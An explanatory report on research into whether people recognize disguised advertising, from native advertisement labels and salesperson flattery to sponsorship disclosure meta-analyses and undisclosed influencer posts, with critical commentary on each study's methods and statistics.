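Amazeen tested the parts of the model that concern motivation and ability. In an online experiment in October 2018, she showed US adults one of two native advertisements under the masthead of *The New York Times*. One was a version of the Bank of America article from her earlier experiment, and the other was a Ben & Jerry's article about making ice cream. Most participants saw a line reading "Sponsored Content by" and the company's name. Controls saw the same articles with an invented reporter's byline.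 To vary motivation, Amazeen told some participants to read only as long as the article kept their interest. She told others to read carefully to the end and said she would ask them about the article's format, topic, author and source.

Amazeen kept the answers of 565 people. Of those who saw the sponsor's name, 20 per cent recognized the article as advertising, compared with 2 per cent of controls, who saw a reporter's name on it. The controls were again reading advertising copy without its label, so the 2 per cent is also a rough measure of how often readers recognize advertising from the text alone, by the bottom-up route. Amazeen did not examine which route readers took when they saw the sponsor's name, but the two groups' pages differed only in the label and byline.

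The odds of recognizing the advertisement were about 6.6 times as high for careful readers as for casual readers. This overstates the effect of motivation, because Amazeen gave all the controls the casual instructions and counted them as casual readers, even though they had no label to find. The careful readers also knew they would be asked about format and source, which is close to being told to look for the label.

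In spring 2019 Amazeen repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 82 communication students, randomly assigning each to a smartphone or a desktop computer. Of the careful readers, 28 per cent recognized the article as advertising, compared with 8 per cent of the casual ones. Recognition was 23 per cent on computers and 5 per cent on phones. No one in the control group called the article advertising.

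These percentages cover all 82 students, including the controls. Her figures imply that eight of 29 careful readers and four of 53 casual readers recognized the advertisement, but 27 of the casual readers were controls. Among students who saw a label, eight of 29 careful readers (28 per cent) recognized the advertisement, compared with four of 26 casual readers (15 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference of that size in such small groups.

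The evidence for a device effect is also weak. Ten of 43 computer users recognized the advertisement, compared with two of 39 phone users, and the difference would not have been statistically significant if two more phone users had recognized it. The computer group also happened to include a larger share of careful readers. When Amazeen controlled for how credible the students found the newspaper, how often they followed the news and which sponsor's article they read, the device estimate stayed significant, but the model as a whole was not (p = 0.073). She concluded that support for the device effect fell short of significance. In the online experiment, where people used their own devices, the difference was in the same direction but not significant, and only about 30 people used a phone or tablet.

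Amazeen also concluded that motivation doesn't make up for a small screen, since careful readers on phones did no better than casual readers on computers. But the groups were small. One of 11 students in the first group recognized the advertisement, compared with three of 25 in the second. Phones plausibly make advertisements harder to recognize, because the text is small and people often read news on them while waiting or travelling. But she also cites qualitative research in which people using a mobile news app could generally identify native advertisements.

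### The busy shopper and the onlooker

Attention matters in face-to-face selling too. Campbell and Kirmani compared the targets of a salesperson's flattery with people who only observed the exchange. A shopper has to talk with the salesperson, look at the goods and decide whether to buy, so she has less mental capacity to spare than an onlooker. The researchers also varied accessibility, meaning how readily a motive to sell comes to mind. According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, they did this by having the salesperson flatter the customer either before the purchase, when praise might help close the sale, or after it.

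When the flattery came before the purchase, shoppers and onlookers both suspected a motive and thought the salesperson less sincere. When it came afterward, the busy shoppers were less likely than the onlookers to suspect a motive and rated the salesperson as more sincere. Campbell and Kirmani explain the difference by dividing judgement into two stages. A person first forms an automatic impression, such as "she seems nice", and may then correct it by considering why the salesperson might want to seem nice. This correction draws on persuasion knowledge and takes effort, so a busy person may never get beyond the first impression.

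The researchers then changed what was on people's minds beforehand, a technique psychologists call priming. Busy shoppers used their persuasion knowledge more when the researchers primed the idea of persuasion motives in a way unrelated to the sale. When the researchers primed ideas unrelated to persuasion, even onlookers with attention to spare could fail to use their persuasion knowledge. Thinking about persuaders' motives made people suspicious, but thinking about persuasion tactics in general did not.

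*Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of course notes, lists four influences on how readily a person thinks of a persuasion motive: what she expects, how strongly she associates the situation with persuasion, and how often and how recently the idea has come to mind. All four probably make the motive easy to think of for a customer walking into a car showroom, but there may be no such help for someone opening a newspaper.

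Besides differing from an onlooker in mental load, a shopper has a reason to want the compliment to be true. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2024), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, argue that leaders who reward flatterers risk looking naive to the people watching, which suggests that onlookers can see a motive that the flattered person misses or prefers to ignore. Onlookers aren't neutral either. HKUST reports that Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta found that overhearing a salesperson flatter another customer causes conflicting emotions. Comparing shoppers with onlookers therefore can't by itself show that mental load makes the difference.

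Shoppers also don't always accept a compliment that comes after the purchase. In *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, Main gave people written scenarios and found that those flattered before a purchase corrected accurately for the ulterior motive, while those flattered afterwards overcorrected. This is compatible with Campbell and Kirmani's result, because shoppers can be less suspicious than onlookers and still be more suspicious than the situation warrants.

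### Questions that do not look like persuasion

Williams and colleagues provide better evidence on mental load, because they randomly assigned it among people who were all targets. Their experiments tested how a sponsor's name changes the effect of questions about flossing and fatty food. In the second experiment, some students counted their own eye blinks while they read and answered the question, and the others counted beforehand.

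Among students who were not distracted, those who saw the dental manufacturers' name reported flossing 1.92 times in the next week, slightly less than the 2.66 times reported by those who had not been asked about flossing. Among students distracted by counting blinks, those who saw the same name reported flossing 4.94 times, compared with 2.70 for those not asked. The question influenced the distracted students almost as much as if no sponsor had been named.

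These figures come from students' own reports, which were not very stable. Students who had not been asked about flossing reported flossing 6.41 times a week in the first experiment and 2.66 in the second. For the third experiment, Williams and colleagues therefore had an assistant secretly record what 191 students chose to eat. The students answered a question about whether they intended to eat fatty food or, in the control group, to watch television. After a ten-minute task, they went to another room for what they thought was a taste test and chose between rice cakes and chocolate chip cookies.

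| Question | Chose cookies, full attention | Chose cookies, counting blinks |
|---|---|---|
| About television | 82.6% | 73.9% |
| About fatty food, no sponsor | 37.0% | 44.1% |
| About fatty food, organic growers' group as sponsor | 78.3% | 39.5% |

Asking students about fatty food roughly halved the share who took cookies. Naming the sponsor cancelled this effect, but only for students who were not counting blinks.

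Because a direct question about persuasion can suggest the answer, the researchers also tested for persuasion knowledge indirectly. They timed how quickly students classified words such as "suspicious", "manipulate" and "coerce" as good or bad, on the principle that people respond faster to ideas already on their minds. Among students with their full attention free, those who saw the sponsor took 0.94 seconds, the fastest of any group, while those who saw no sponsor took 1.12 seconds.

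The blink counters probably did read the sponsor's name. In a pretest with 28 students, 79 per cent of those counting blinks could pick the sponsor out of a list of six names, compared with 86 per cent of the others. The sample is too small to rule out some difference, but most of the distracted students had clearly noticed the name. They did not go on to think about what an organic growers' group might want from them. A reader could likewise fail on the top-down route by seeing who paid for an article and thinking no more about it.

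Williams and colleagues' fourth experiment had no sponsor for participants to notice. The 108 students first read what looked like the abstract of a research article. For some, it explained that asking people about their intentions changes their behaviour, while for others it covered an unrelated topic. All of them then read about Teach for America, a real volunteer programme, and could leave their address to receive more information. Among students who had read the unrelated abstract, 12 of 35 left an address if they had been asked whether they intended to take part, compared with 4 of 35 if they had not. Among those who had learned about the effect before being asked, 5 of 38 did. This last group rated the question's persuasive intent at 5.24 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.77 among students who were asked after reading the unrelated abstract. The abstract and the question came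 in the same session, so the experiment can't show how long such learning lasts.

Schneider, Tahk and Krosnick reanalysed data from a related 2006 study by the same three researchers and questioned its methods and conclusions. Fitzsimons, Block and Williams (2007) defended the study and reported several replications in *Asking questions about vices really does increase vice behavior*. The increase they defended is the opposite of the effect for fatty food, where asking reduced the behaviour. Williams and colleagues expect the direction to depend on people's attitudes to the behaviour, but this makes it harder to predict what a given question will do.

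### Vigilance as a state of mind

Some people are already on guard when a message reaches them. In *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, Kirmani and Zhu (2007) studied people with a promotion focus, who see their goals as hopes and look for gains, and people with a prevention focus, who see the same goals as duties and try to avoid mistakes. They produced these states in 129 students by having them list either their hopes and aspirations or their duties and obligations.

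The students then saw an advertisement for an invented digital camera called Calan, which cited a study in which consumers rated its pictures as better than its rivals'. The researchers made three versions:

- *Consumer Reports*, an independent source, had compared Calan with named brands, such as Canon and Kodak.
- *Consumer Reports* had compared it with an unnamed "leading brand".
- Calan's own maker had compared it with an unnamed "leading brand".

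Whether they had been thinking about duties or hopes, students were suspicious when Calan's maker had run the study and not especially suspicious when an independent source had named the rivals. The two groups differed only when the study was independent but the rival was unnamed. In that case, the duties group liked the camera less and wrote an average of 1.00 suspicious or sceptical thoughts, such as asking which brand was meant, compared with 0.17 in the hopes group. Both groups wrote about the same number of thoughts overall, so the duties group does not seem to have been thinking harder. They were apparently readier to see an ambiguous claim as manipulative.

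In a second study, Kirmani and Zhu showed 82 students only the version with the independent source and the unnamed rival. Some students first read a newspaper article about a chief executive who had faked his company's accounts, and others read about a Volkswagen concept car. The fraud article, which did not mention advertising, raised the average number of suspicious thoughts from 0.30 to 0.90 among students thinking about hopes. Students who read it and then thought about duties averaged 0.95. Students in the two states of mind objected to manipulation about equally, but without the fraud article they differed in how readily they saw the camera's claim as a sign of manipulation.

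Deceptive advertising can make people wary in a similar way. According to Ray, Darke and Robin Ritchie found that people who had encountered one deceptive advertisement distrusted later ones, including those from other companies, even 24 hours afterwards.

None of this shows that vigilant people judge more accurately. Calan is fictional, so the students could not be right or wrong about its rivals. Wary people may have both a higher hit rate and a higher false alarm rate, as did people strongly motivated to make sense of their surroundings. The fraud article is also the kind of one-sided prompt that Isaac and Grayson warn about.

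### Which triggers a persuader can remove

Most of these triggers lead the target to wonder what someone else stands to gain from her response. A sponsor's name, a compliment just before a sale and a comparison with an unnamed rival can all have this effect. Kirmani and Campbell's chapter in *Social Psychology of Consumer Behavior* lists other cues that can too, such as a product placed in a story where it doesn't belong, or a company's promise to give part of its proceeds to charity. The role of motives would explain why priming people with motives made them suspicious and priming them with tactics did not. The target also needs enough attention to think about those motives, which the blink counters lacked.

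A persuader controls many of these cues. He can save the compliment until after the sale, match the article to the pages around it, mention the brand less often and ask his question without naming a sponsor. He can also approach people when they are busy. Many countries require a disclosure on advertising, so a law-abiding advertiser can't remove the label, but he can make it small or vague. Advertisers also have a reason to name the brand, because an article that never mentions a manufacturer will probably sell few of its heat pumps. Someone who only wants to change readers' opinion of heat pumps can leave the brand out altogether.

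The persuader has much less control over the target's experience, her state of mind and the friend standing next to her. But wariness may not help her much when the message lacks suspicious cues. When the camera advertisement cited an independent source and named the rival brands, students thinking about duties were no more suspicious than the others. Wariness alone may also fail to expose a covert message if it looks equally innocent.

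Knowledge of a specific technique is harder for a persuader to get around. The students who had read about intention questions recognized one as persuasion without a sponsor's name to alert them. This is compatible with Campbell and Kirmani's finding that thinking about tactics does not arouse suspicion, because they primed tactics in general, whereas these students had just learned what one kind of question does to people. Such knowledge covers only techniques that someone has identified and explained to the target, so a persuader can switch to one the target has not heard of.

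## What sponsorship labels do to recognition and resistance

Advertisers can remove or soften most of the cues that reveal a disguised advertisement, but regulators can require a label. The label protects the reader of the heat pump feature only if she sees the words "partner content", takes them to mean that someone paid for the article, realizes that whoever paid wants to change her mind, and then responds differently. Researchers can count how many people complete the early steps, because eye tracking records who looked at a label and a question about advertising identifies who recognized the article as an advertisement. For the later steps, they mostly have average scores on rating scales.

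### Who sees the label

The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments in which Wojdynski and Evans tested the wording and position of labels. In the first, 242 people read a page with two stories, an ordinary editorial piece and a native advertisement that quoted an executive of an invented company. The advertisement's label used one of four wordings ("advertising", "sponsored by", "brand voice" or "presented by") and appeared at the top, middle or bottom of the page, which made 12 versions. Only 17 people, or 7 per cent, identified the native advertisement as advertising.

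Readers were about seven times as likely to recognize the advertisement when the label used "advertising" or "sponsored" as when it used "brand voice" or "presented by". Only 17 people recognized it, however, so a few different answers would have changed that ratio considerably. If each wording went to about a quarter of the readers, roughly 15 of 121 recognized the advertisement under the clearer labels and two of 121 under the vaguer ones. Nearly nine in ten readers did not recognize it even with the clearer labels, and Amazeen and Wojdynski later found much the same with "paid advertisement from".

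In the second experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked readers' eyes and found that 40 per cent looked at the label when it was at the top of the page, 90 per cent when it was in the middle and 60 per cent when it was at the bottom. Only 17 per cent of readers identified the article as advertising. If equal numbers saw each version, about 63 per cent of readers looked at the label, so at least 46 per cent looked at it without identifying the article as advertising, more than the 37 per cent who never looked. Some of the 46 per cent may have looked at the label without reading it, which an eye-tracker can't distinguish from reading.

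Wojdynski and Evans found that readers were more likely to recognize the advertising when the label was in the middle or at the bottom than when it was at the top, and that differences in how much they looked at the label accounted for this effect. But Netimperative, a trade publication, describes the middle label as sitting in an outlined box, so the box may have drawn some of the attention credited to position. The result is still awkward for the Federal Trade Commission, which had recommended that native advertisements in print carry the label at the top, where the fewest readers looked.

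Neither experiment included a version without a label, so they can show which labels work better, but not how much any label adds to what readers would have worked out for themselves.

Memory tests give similar estimates of how many people miss labels. In *Disclosure-Driven Recognition of Native Advertising*, 104 people in the Netherlands read a version of a blog post about bicycle lights that had the line "this post is sponsored by AXA" under the title. All participants had been asked to read carefully. Afterwards, 45 per cent of the 104 chose that line when offered three possible labels and "none of the above". Of the 102 people whose version had no label, 16 per cent chose one of the three anyway, so a few of the correct answers were probably guesses. *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, Boerman and Van Reijmersdal's review of 21 studies, also found that awareness of labels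 was rather low, but that labels activated people's persuasion knowledge when they noticed them.

### Seeing a label without understanding it

Facebook changed the labels on its political advertisements in 2018 to identify who had paid for them. Binford describes an eye-tracking experiment with 120 people, who looked at the new label. But its wording did not improve their ability to identify who had paid, even though the label named the payer.

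A reader may also understand that someone paid for a message without thinking about what the payment bought. In *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, distracted students could usually pick out the sponsor's name but did not use it. *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020) suggests that warning people beforehand can help. The researchers showed a label to some people but not others, and first gave half of each group a separate warning meant to activate their persuasion knowledge. The label alone did not always alert people. Among those who had received the warning or already knew a lot about how the media work, it did more to increase distrust of the content and reactance, the urge to push back when people think someone is limiting their freedom to decide.

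The remedy has an obvious cost. Outside an experiment, someone would have to deliver the warning, and readers would have to notice that too.

### How much a label changes

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 473 results from 57 data sets. Each result compares people who saw labeled sponsored content with people who saw it unlabeled. The content included product placements on television, sponsored blog posts and games built around a brand.

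Eisend and colleagues expressed the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the label made no difference. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the number of times out of 100 that a randomly chosen person who saw a label would score higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. If the label had no effect, that number would be 50. The conversion assumes that the two groups are equal in size and that their scores follow bell curves of equal width.

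| Response | Correlation with seeing a label | Pairs in which the person who saw the label scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition as advertising | .255 | 65 in 100 |
| Understanding of persuasive intent | .257 | 65 in 100 |
| Resistance, such as scepticism or critical thinking | .110 | 56 in 100 |
| Credibility of the message or its source | −.132 | 43 in 100 |
| Attitude to the brand | −.108 | 44 in 100 |
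| Intention to buy or otherwise favour the brand | −.023 (not significant) | 49 in 100 |

Labels help people recognize advertising and understand its purpose, but the effect is moderate. Whether someone saw a label accounts for about 6.5 per cent of the variation in recognition, and the rest comes from the people, the content, the particular label and measurement error. The effects on resistance and brand attitude are less than half as large, and the effect on intentions is too small to distinguish from zero. Eisend and colleagues adjusted the correlations upward to correct for measurement error, so the raw differences in the original studies were somewhat smaller.

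A correlation of about .25 doesn't show how many people recognized paid content, because a label could have raised recognition from 3 to 18 per cent or from 40 to 65 per cent. The meta-analysis is therefore compatible with the low hit rates that researchers have found for news articles. It also provides no false alarm rate, because the people who saw no label were looking at paid content too.

Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, especially for recognition, so the average is a poor guide to what any one label will do. There is less reason to worry that journals favoured studies with striking results, because Eisend and colleagues found no significant difference in correlations between published papers and unpublished ones, such as doctoral theses.

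### From recognition to resistance

People who recognize that content is advertising don't necessarily like the brand less. Eisend and colleagues built a path model to study the steps between recognizing an ad and judging the brand. The method uses the correlations among a set of responses to estimate how strongly each response is associated with the next, holding the others constant.

In the model, recognition was associated with better recall of the brand (.363) but had almost no relation to how much people liked it (−.023). Understanding of persuasive intent was associated with a less favourable attitude to the brand (−.326) and had no significant relation to recall (.054). So if the reader of the heat pump feature realizes that it is an advertisement but thinks no further about it, the main effect may be that she remembers the manufacturer's name. If she also considers what the manufacturer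 wants from her, she will probably think a little less of the company.

Eisend and colleagues explain the effect on memory as priming. A label draws attention to the brand, and people remember what they attend to. Recall correlated at .319 with labels that named the brand and at −.040 with labels that did not. They attribute the effect on attitudes to people trying to correct their judgement when they sense an attempt to influence them. They therefore advise advertisers to use sponsored content for new products that need to become known, and to choose formats that require no label when the aim is a better image.

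The model also helps explain why labels have so little effect on people's opinions, because each stage passes on only part of the effect of the one before. The coefficient linking seeing a label to understanding was .257, and the one linking understanding to attitude was −.326. Their product, the effect along the whole chain, is about −.08, and the total across all routes in the model is −.077.

Only about 30 per cent of the label's effect on understanding came through recognition, although researchers usually assume that people must recognize an advertisement before they can understand its purpose. A reader may see the word "sponsored" and suspect a motive without ever classifying the article as advertising. Amazeen and Wojdynski worried that their question about advertising would miss such readers.

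The evidence for these paths is limited. The original experimenters randomly assigned labels, but they could not do the same for recognition or understanding. Someone who already dislikes a brand may be quicker to see an ulterior motive, in which case the attitude produces the understanding. The correlation between recognition and understanding comes from only four results. The model fits the data almost perfectly, but it uses 19 paths to reproduce 21 correlations, so it had little room to fit badly. Eisend and Tarrahi's later meta-analysis does support the last part of the chain, from persuasion knowledge to less favourable evaluations.

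### Which labels work, and for whom

Results vary between studies partly because the labels differed and so did the people who saw them. Eisend and colleagues compared groups of results to find out which differences mattered.

| Comparison | Response | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label uses the word "advertising" or does not | Recognition | .418 | .204 |
| Label states the persuasive intent or does not | Understanding of intent | .449 | .203 |
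| Participants all aware of the label, or not all | Recognition | .396 | .209 |
| Adults or minors | Recognition | .300 | .019 |
| Purely visual label or another kind, such as audio | Recognition | .287 | .019 |

Labels with the word "advertising" correlated about twice as strongly with recognition as other labels did. If one person who saw a label were compared with one who didn't, the person who saw it would score higher 74 times in 100 with an "advertising" label and 62 times in 100 with another label. Stating the intent, such as by telling viewers that the content is meant to persuade them, made a similar difference to understanding. Both results fit the idea that many people fail at the second and third stages because they have to work out what the usual labels mean. To understand "partner content", for example, a reader has to know what a partner is, what partners pay for and why.

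Only six results came from labels that stated the intent, though, compared with 57 from labels that did not. The results also come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways. For example, a researcher who chooses an unusually frank label may also make it larger.

People who remember a label recognize more advertising, but they may be more attentive people who would have recognized more even without it. Making inattentive readers look at the same label might not help them as much. Wojdynski and Evans's comparison of label positions is better evidence that getting people to look matters, because the difference in attention came from moving the label.

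Across ten results, labels had almost no effect on minors' recognition on average. But in the study of 3,149 adolescents described earlier, a full label clearly raised recognition. "Minors" includes both small children and older teenagers, whose experience of advertising differs a great deal. Eisend and colleagues call for more research on young people, who need labels most because they know least about persuasion.

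Labels had similar effects in online and traditional media, and on students and non-students. The damage to the brand was smaller in more recently collected data, while the effect on recognition showed no significant trend over time. People may have grown used to labels and stopped holding them against the advertiser, so that they resist the advertising less but recognize it as often as before.

### Labels before and after the message

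Television viewers can see a label before, during or after a programme. In *Can disclosures lead consumers to resist covert persuasion?* (2013), Margaret Campbell, Gina Mohr and Peeter Verlegh report three experiments on whether this timing matters for subtle product placements. In the first, people instructed to avoid a placement's influence were able to correct for it, adjusting both their attitude to the brand and the brands they said they remembered.

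The other two experiments tested whether a label alone has the same effect. University of Colorado Boulder's *Covert product placements in TV shows increase consumers’ memories and brand attitudes* (2013) describes one experiment in which people watched a sitcom that showed a breakfast cereal for a few seconds. Later they listed the first cereals that came to mind. People who had seen a real brand were more than three times as likely to name it among their first three as people who had seen an invented cereal, and they liked the brand much better.

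When a label before the show disclosed that it contained sponsored placements, the placement no longer made viewers more likely to list the cereal brand, but it still made them like the brand better. When the label came after the show, both effects disappeared.

A label can make people less likely to name a cereal they have just seen, even if they haven't forgotten it. Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh write of correcting "stated recall", and a viewer who suspects that the placement brought the cereal to mind can leave it off her list. Liking is harder to correct in advance, perhaps because a viewer who has read a general warning doesn't yet know which product will appear, and is following the story by the time it does. After the show, she can think back to the cereal and ask whether seeing it affected her.

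Other studies also find that late labels have more negative effects. In the meta-analysis, labels shown after the content had a correlation of −.348 with attitude to the brand, compared with −.048 for labels shown at other times. For credibility, the correlations were −.423 and −.014. But for understanding of persuasive intent, they were nearly equal (.278 and .254). If people understood the intent about equally well either way, something else must explain their harsher judgement after late labels. They may have known better what to correct for, or they may have resented learning that someone had misled them. The figure for understanding after late labels comes from only five results, however, so the meta-analysis could have missed a real difference.

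Labels shown during the content, by contrast, were associated with better brand recall (.228 compared with .054) and, on average, did not reduce credibility. An advertiser required to carry a label would therefore probably prefer one during the content, while a regulator who wants people to correct their opinions has some reason to prefer one at the end.

Mohr points out that a late label has the practical advantage of not interrupting the programme. But it reaches only the people who are still there at the end. In Wojdynski and Evans's experiment, 60 per cent of readers looked at the label at the bottom of the page, and people reading at home may well abandon an article earlier than people in a laboratory. A late label also leaves the viewer unprotected while she is watching, because the change of meaning happens afterwards, when she reinterprets the cereal as a tactic. If a researcher then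 asks her whether the show contained advertising, her "yes" is evidence that she read the label, not that she noticed the persuasion.

### Credit for openness

A label can make a persuader look honest, and *Disclosure-Driven Recognition of Native Advertising* tests whether this helps the advertiser, using the post about bicycle lights. The post mentioned AXA, a real brand of lights, twice and appeared below the logo of either AXA or the Dutch ministry of justice and security. Half of the 206 participants also saw the line about AXA's sponsorship.

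The label had no overall effect on attitude to AXA or on intentions to buy its lights. It also did not make participants more likely to agree that the post was advertising, contained advertising or was sponsored. Their agreement averaged 5.47 on a seven-point scale, so most seem to have thought the post was advertising or sponsored with or without the label, at least once a questionnaire raised the subject. But people who saw the label rated the post as more transparent about who had paid for it.

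The researchers then looked only at the 133 people who correctly remembered whether their version had a label. In this group, the label made people surer that the post was advertising, which went with a more critical view of the post and a less favourable attitude to AXA. But it also made the post seem much more transparent, which went with a less critical view and a more favourable attitude. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

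This is suggestive, but the evidence for the second effect is weaker than it looks. One of the statements used to measure transparency was "The blog was labelled as sponsored", and anyone who remembered the label would almost have to agree with it. Restricting the analysis to people with correct memories also removed 57 of the 104 who had seen a label, so the remaining groups were no longer truly random. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for an effect in the predicted direction to count as significant.

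Among people with correct memories, those who saw no label rated the post as less transparent under the ministry's logo than under AXA's. In this experiment, people who saw a label rated the two versions about equally transparent. A company's logo already gives readers some idea of who is behind a message and what they want, so a label adds more information when the message comes from a body with no product to sell.

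In *Consumer Responses to Covert Marketing Communications*, Ju, Lee and Sherrick (2022) studied how 600 American internet users responded to native advertising in the news labeled either "advertisement" or the vaguer "brand voice." The clearer word made the sponsorship seem more transparent, which turned the word's indirect effect on evaluations from negative to positive, especially when the label was prominent. The wording most likely to help readers recognize an advertisement may therefore also make them more willing to accept it.

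Eisend and colleagues' results show traces of the same effect. When their model accounts for recognition and understanding, labels are associated with slightly less resistance (−.069), although the researchers had expected more resistance. Labels with the word "advertising" did not lower credibility on average, while other labels did. Both findings are consistent with readers giving some credit for candour, but neither study design could show that this is the reason.

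Advertisers can try to seem more honest without giving readers any more information. *Disclosure-Driven Recognition of Native Advertising* cites a 2016 experiment by Hwang and Jeong in which bloggers added a statement that their opinions were honest. Readers responded less negatively to these posts than to posts with a simple label or none. But readers can't check such a statement, and a dishonest blogger can make it as easily as an honest one.

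### What people do when the label is real

Most of this research measures what people say they think or intend, but field experiments record what they do. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) describes one that researchers ran with Zomato, a mobile restaurant search service. They randomly showed some users a paid listing without an advertising label and others the same listing with one. The experiment covered 265,975 people and 622 restaurants over about six weeks, according to a version of the article that Brandknew published. Labelling the listing as an advertisement increased calls to the restaurant by 77 per cent.

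The increase is relative, so the absolute difference may be small. If two users in a thousand would have called a restaurant without a label, 77 per cent more means between three and four in a thousand. But calls rose, and one would expect them to fall if labels mainly provoked resistance.

Sahni and Nair reached a similar conclusion from a field experiment on restaurant advertisements in a mobile search app. Users seemed to look at the advertisements and evaluate the advertisers deliberately, and clear labelling benefited the advertisers. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) reports that subtle advertisements sometimes tricked people into clicking but were no more effective overall than prominently labelled ones. According to Sahni, people take in the advertisement and may look up the restaurant later, so the advertising doesn't work through clicks. Both accounts concern restaurant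 search on phones and may draw on some of the same data, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

The most likely explanation is the one Kirmani and Campbell give for expensive campaigns, which consumers sometimes take as a sign of quality. A diner may reason that a restaurant willing to pay for attention expects its customers to come back. To her, the label is useful information about the restaurant, and she has little to resist because the listing makes no argument and looks the same with or without the label. The heat pump feature, by contrast, persuades partly because the reader believes an independent reporter wrote it, and a label she noticed and understood would remove that belief.

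## Whether followers recognize paid posts by influencers

The heat pump manufacturer might approach an influencer instead of a newspaper. An influencer is someone who has built an audience on social media and earns money by promoting brands to it. This one films the renovation of her house for 200,000 people. Her followers have watched her tile a bathroom and argue with a plumber, and some feel that they know her. Psychologists call this one-sided closeness a parasocial relationship. One evening she shows them her new heat pump and says that the house has never been so warm.

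Native advertising in a newspaper imitates the work of reporters. An influencer's paid video doesn't have to imitate anything, because she films her unpaid videos in the same kitchen and recommends products in those too. Followers also learn less than newspaper readers do from finding out about the payment. Readers of a paid article about heat pumps learn that no independent reporter vouched for them, whereas an influencer who was paid to recommend her heat pump may still like it.

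The manufacturer can pay her a fee, give her the heat pump, or pay her a commission on each sale made through an affiliate link, which records who sent the buyer. It can also give her a personal discount code, which saves her followers money and lets the manufacturer count the buyers she brought in. In *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026), the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) also counts a discounted rate or a free trip as payment.

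Brands often get some control over what an influencer posts. In *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, Ershov, He and Seiler (2025) describe sample contracts that list the hashtags, phrases and links an influencer must include. They also describe industry advice that brands should tell influencers to avoid negative language and not to mention competitors. A follower could therefore guess correctly that an influencer got a heat pump for free without realizing that the manufacturer helped decide what she said about it.

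### How much paid content has no label

Outsiders can't usually see a payment, so anyone who counts unlabelled advertisements has to infer which posts are advertisements in the first place.

In 2023 consumer protection authorities in 22 EU countries checked the posts of 576 influencers for promotions that earned them money or other benefits. The European Commission published the results in February 2024. Of these influencers, 558 had posted commercial content, and only 112 of those (20 per cent) systematically disclosed it. More than a third did not use the platforms' own labels, such as Instagram's "paid partnership", and some wrote "collaboration" or thanked the brand. The share of unlabelled posts could be well below 80 per cent, because an influencer who labels nine advertisements out of ten does not disclose systematically.

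For *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025), the ASA randomly selected 212 Instagram and TikTok accounts with at least 50,000 followers, collected their posts between July and October 2024, and drew a sample of 3,734. An AI model classified 1,715 as unlikely to be advertising, and experts reviewed the other 2,019. The experts judged 769 to be advertisements, of which 438 (57 per cent) had an adequate label.

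The reviewers identified advertisements by looking for discount codes, affiliate links, known deals between the influencer and the brand, and labels on the post itself or on related posts. Counting a post's own label as evidence probably makes the 57 per cent figure too high, because reviewers could easily identify a labelled advertisement but might mistake an unlabelled one for an ordinary post if it had no code, link or known deal. When they weren't sure whether a label was adequate, they also counted it as adequate.

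Disclosure seems to be improving in the UK. The ASA monitored 122 Instagram accounts for a 2021 report and again later, and the share of their advertisements with adequate labels rose from 35 to 49 per cent, although the method changed in between. Disclosure also varies widely by subject. In November 2025 the ASA examined 276 travel advertisements and found that 20 per cent had adequate labels, 11 per cent had inadequate ones such as "gifted" or "hosted", and 69 per cent had none. The ASA picked travel because of its poor record, so these figures don't apply to influencers in general.

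Ershov and colleagues estimated that a much higher share of sponsored posts on Twitter, 96 per cent, were undisclosed. They collected about 101 million tweets from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 brands. Only 773,393 carried a label such as #ad. To find unlabelled advertisements among the rest, they trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort texts.

The researchers trained a classifier using the labelled tweets as examples of paid writing. No one had a collection of tweets known to be unpaid, so for unpaid examples they used unlabelled tweets that contained at least one of the 20 most common phrases in unlabelled tweets, such as "laugh out loud", and none of the 20 most common in labelled ones, such as "limited edition". They deleted these phrases before training so that the classifier had to learn from the other words. On tweets it had not seen before, it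 correctly classified 91.8 per cent of the unpaid ones and 89.2 per cent of the paid ones.

The classifier then marked 24 per cent of the remaining 97 million tweets as paid. Some of these were mistakes, since it would have marked 8.2 per cent as paid even if none were. Correcting for these mistakes and for the paid tweets it missed reduced the share to 19.6 per cent, or about 19 million tweets. Adding the 773,393 disclosed paid tweets gives a total of nearly 20 million, 96 per cent of them undisclosed.

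This correction assumes that the classifier is as accurate on ordinary tweets as on the chosen examples, and Ershov and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may be more casual than the average unpaid tweet. If the classifier wrongly marked 20 per cent of ordinary tweets as paid, the same arithmetic would give about 5.6 million hidden advertisements and an undisclosed share of 88 per cent. At 24 per cent, it would give no hidden advertisements. The researchers also trained a more cautious version, using a random mix of unlabelled tweets as the unpaid examples, and with it they estimated an undisclosed share of 82 per cent.

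A more basic problem is that the classifier detects commercial language, which people sometimes use without being paid. Someone who tweets at a brand to enter a prize draw may sound much like an influencer. Affiliate links involve less guesswork, because they show that the poster can earn a commission. Ershov and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Arunesh Mathur and others, which found that 93 per cent of YouTube posts with such links and 95 per cent of those on Pinterest had no disclosure. This is strong evidence that people once almost never disclosed this form of payment. The ASA's later figures suggest that British influencers with large followings now disclose considerably more often, though still far from consistently.

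### Telling paid posts from sincere ones

Followers often have no label to rely on, so they have to judge from the post itself. For the ASA's *Consumer Awareness and Understanding of Influencer Marketing* (2025), the research firm MTM tested how well people can do this. In July 2025 it showed imitation Instagram and TikTok feeds to 1,900 people in the UK, aged 13 to 64, and asked for their gut reaction to each post, with the options "definitely an ad", "maybe an ad" and "not an ad". Each person saw four of eight real influencer ads, mixed in with brands' own ads and several kinds of unpaid post.

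| Type of post | Paid advertising? | "Definitely an ad" |
|---|---|---|
| Brands' own advertisements | Yes | 74% |
| Influencers' advertisements | Yes | 54% |
| Reviews | No | 51% |
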